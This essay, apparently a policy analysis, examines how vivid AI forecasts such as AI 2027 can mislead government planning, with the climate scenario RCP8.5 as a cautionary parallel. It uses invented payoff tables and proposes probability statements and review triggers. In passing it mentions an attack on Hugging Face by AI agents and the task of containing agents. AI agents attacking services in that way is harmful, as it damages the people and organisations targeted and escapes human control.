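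Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, estimate that the new high scenario would lead to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, and the medium one, which continues current policies, to about 2.8°C. They also show that the medium scenario is 1.7°C cooler than RCP8.5 but only 0.7°C cooler than the average of the older scenarios without climate policy. An official who took RCP8.5 for the expected future would therefore credit clean energy and climate policy with more than twice as much progress as the evidence supports.

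### Preparing for the wrong threat

Governments have limited time and money, so preparing for one threat can leave them less ready for others. The American smallpox vaccination programme, for example, took staff from other health work. An official who prepared for the plot of AI 2027 would have concentrated on keeping Chinese spies out of American AI companies. In the summer of 2026, the more urgent problem was containing AI agents, and protection against theft only partly helps with that.

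Sarma and colleagues share Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that hasty rules could favour large companies and restrict tools that defenders need. They add that these harms are spread out and slow to appear, and that nobody can count the research that never took place, so a vivid disaster scenario easily outweighs them. The argument that it is better to prepare too much than too little can also justify almost any amount of spending. But some early preparation, such as having staff who can test AI systems, would be useful whenever AGI arrives, even if that is not until 2050.

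An invented example shows how a persuasive story can lead to the wrong choice. A government can pay either for an emergency programme designed for AGI by 2028 or for a permanent team of experts. The figures are the benefit of each, in arbitrary units:

| Policy | AGI by the end of 2028 | AGI later, or never |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 100 | −20 |
| Permanent team | 60 | 10 |

If AGI has a 25 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, the permanent team is worth 22.5 on average and the emergency programme 10. The emergency programme is better only when the chance is above about 43 percent. An official who reads a gripping story set in 2027 and concludes that the chance is 60 percent would choose the emergency programme, even if the story contained no new evidence about when AGI will arrive.

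### When the date passes

A forecaster can assign the right probabilities and still seem wrong, because a story set in the most likely year will probably get the date wrong. The AI Futures Project has already moved its dates later and then earlier again. Sarma and colleagues consider such revisions healthy, and think it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. A planner could reasonably agree, but a politician who opposes regulation has an incentive to treat a missed date as proof that the danger was imaginary.

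AI forecasters also have a poor reputation. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would reach human level, in which experts' forecasts closely resembled both non-experts' forecasts and earlier predictions that had failed.

RCP8.5 shows how opponents can use a correction. In May 2025, the White House's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* cited federal agencies' use of the scenario as an example of misused science, noting that scientists themselves had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. A year later, when the new scenarios came out, President Trump announced that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

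The danger was smaller than RCP8.5 suggested, but it remained. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of scenario modellers, notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. Hausfather and colleagues add that the new high scenario roughly matches RCP8.5's warming by 2150.

If 2028 begins without superintelligence, officials will have reason to doubt the fastest forecasts, and the case for AI regulation will be weaker where it relied on them. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents will still be a reason to regulate. People who supported regulation because of that attack will find their position easier to defend than those who relied on a predicted date.

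### Forecasts that influence what they predict

Forecasts about AI can affect how it develops. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people, which may speed up development. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry adopted it as a baseline for planning, and companies tried to keep up because they expected their competitors to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

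Moore's law helped companies coordinate their investments. A forecast of an arms race could do harm in the same way. Suppose that two countries are each deciding whether to race for superintelligence, and that each values the outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

In a simple example, two countries each choose whether to race to build advanced AI. Each gets 10 if both hold back, 8 if it races alone, 4 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If each thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other will race, holding back is worth 7.5 on average and racing is worth 7, so both hold back. If a persuasive scenario raises that estimate to 40 percent, holding back is worth 6 and racing is worth 6.4. Both countries then race, and the scenario appears to have been right,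 although it caused the race.

Nobody has shown that an AI forecast has had this effect, and American officials saw AI as a contest with China well before AI 2027 was published. The effect also depends on the numbers in the example. If racing while the other country holds back were worth 12 instead of 8, each country would race whatever it expected the other to do, and a forecast would change nothing. With the value at 8, a believable story about cooperation could also prevent a race, which is an argument for writing scenarios like AI 2040.

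Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. If AI 2027 persuaded companies to improve their security and this prevented the theft it describes, the scenario would look wrong because companies had acted on it. Writers can partly guard against this by stating beforehand what they expect to happen if governments take their advice.

### Several scenarios, stated probabilities and triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to build several scenarios instead of planning around one date. They would start with serious and difficult futures that nobody has prepared for, then look for measures that help in most of them. They also say security rules should respond to what AI can do in a laboratory, before companies release it. Most help for workers, in their view, can wait until AI visibly affects jobs, provided governments have already set up the programmes to deliver it.

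Even a set of several AI scenarios needs at least one that continues current trends and policies, as the new medium climate scenario does. RCP8.5 was one of four scenarios, but it was the only one people could use to see what would happen without climate policy. Someone following RAND's advice to choose serious and difficult futures could easily leave out the scenario that continues current trends, and readers would then be likely to treat one of the alarming futures as normal.

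Stated probabilities would help, but Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to give any for their scenarios. They argue that the methods for assigning them depend on judgements that researchers don't share, and say only that they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. This is honest, but even a rough figure such as "about one in ten" would make it harder for others to present the highest scenario as the expected one.

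Writers also have to put the probability where readers will see it. The scientists who developed RCP8.5 explained in 2011 that it was near the top of the range, but most people who used it missed or ignored the explanation. An AI scenario could give the overall probability of its ending on the first page, however that ending comes about, and then the probability of each step the ending requires.

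Tversky and Kahneman found that people make the conjunction error much less often when they think about numbers of cases instead of percentages. An adviser could therefore ask an official to imagine 100 possible futures and say in how many of them humans lose control of AI, then in how many of those China has stolen a model first. This wording makes it obvious that the second number can't be larger than the first. *Burdensome Details*, a LessWrong essay about the conjunction fallacy, warns that correcting oneself in a direct comparison like this is only a "band-aid". The official may make the same mistake with the next scenario, when nobody supplies the comparison.

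RAND's last remedy is to set observable triggers for reconsidering a plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest doing so when more than half of AI research is automated, or when AI can complete several-week software projects without help.

The software trigger needs a more exact definition. In December 2025, METR estimated that a leading model had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. A two-week project takes about 80 hours, or four more doublings. AI would reach that length in spring 2028 if task length doubled every seven months, and in spring 2027 if it doubled every four. The trigger would come later if the government required an 80 percent success rate. If officials hadn't settled the definition beforehand, they could spend months arguing about whether the trigger had been reached.

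Sarma and colleagues also advise against triggers that automatically set off a particular policy. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, and governments changed little in response. The right reaction also depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. A sensible compromise is a trigger that requires a review by a fixed deadline but leaves the decision to the officials in charge. The review should rely on outside inspectors, because a company that would face a review at 50 percent automation has a reason to report a lower figure.

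Governments should set triggers for slow progress as well, such as a year in which AI gets no better at long tasks. An early detailed criticism of RCP8.5's coal use appeared in 2017, but the scenario was not retired until nine years later. A fixed review date would have required its users to consider that criticism much sooner.
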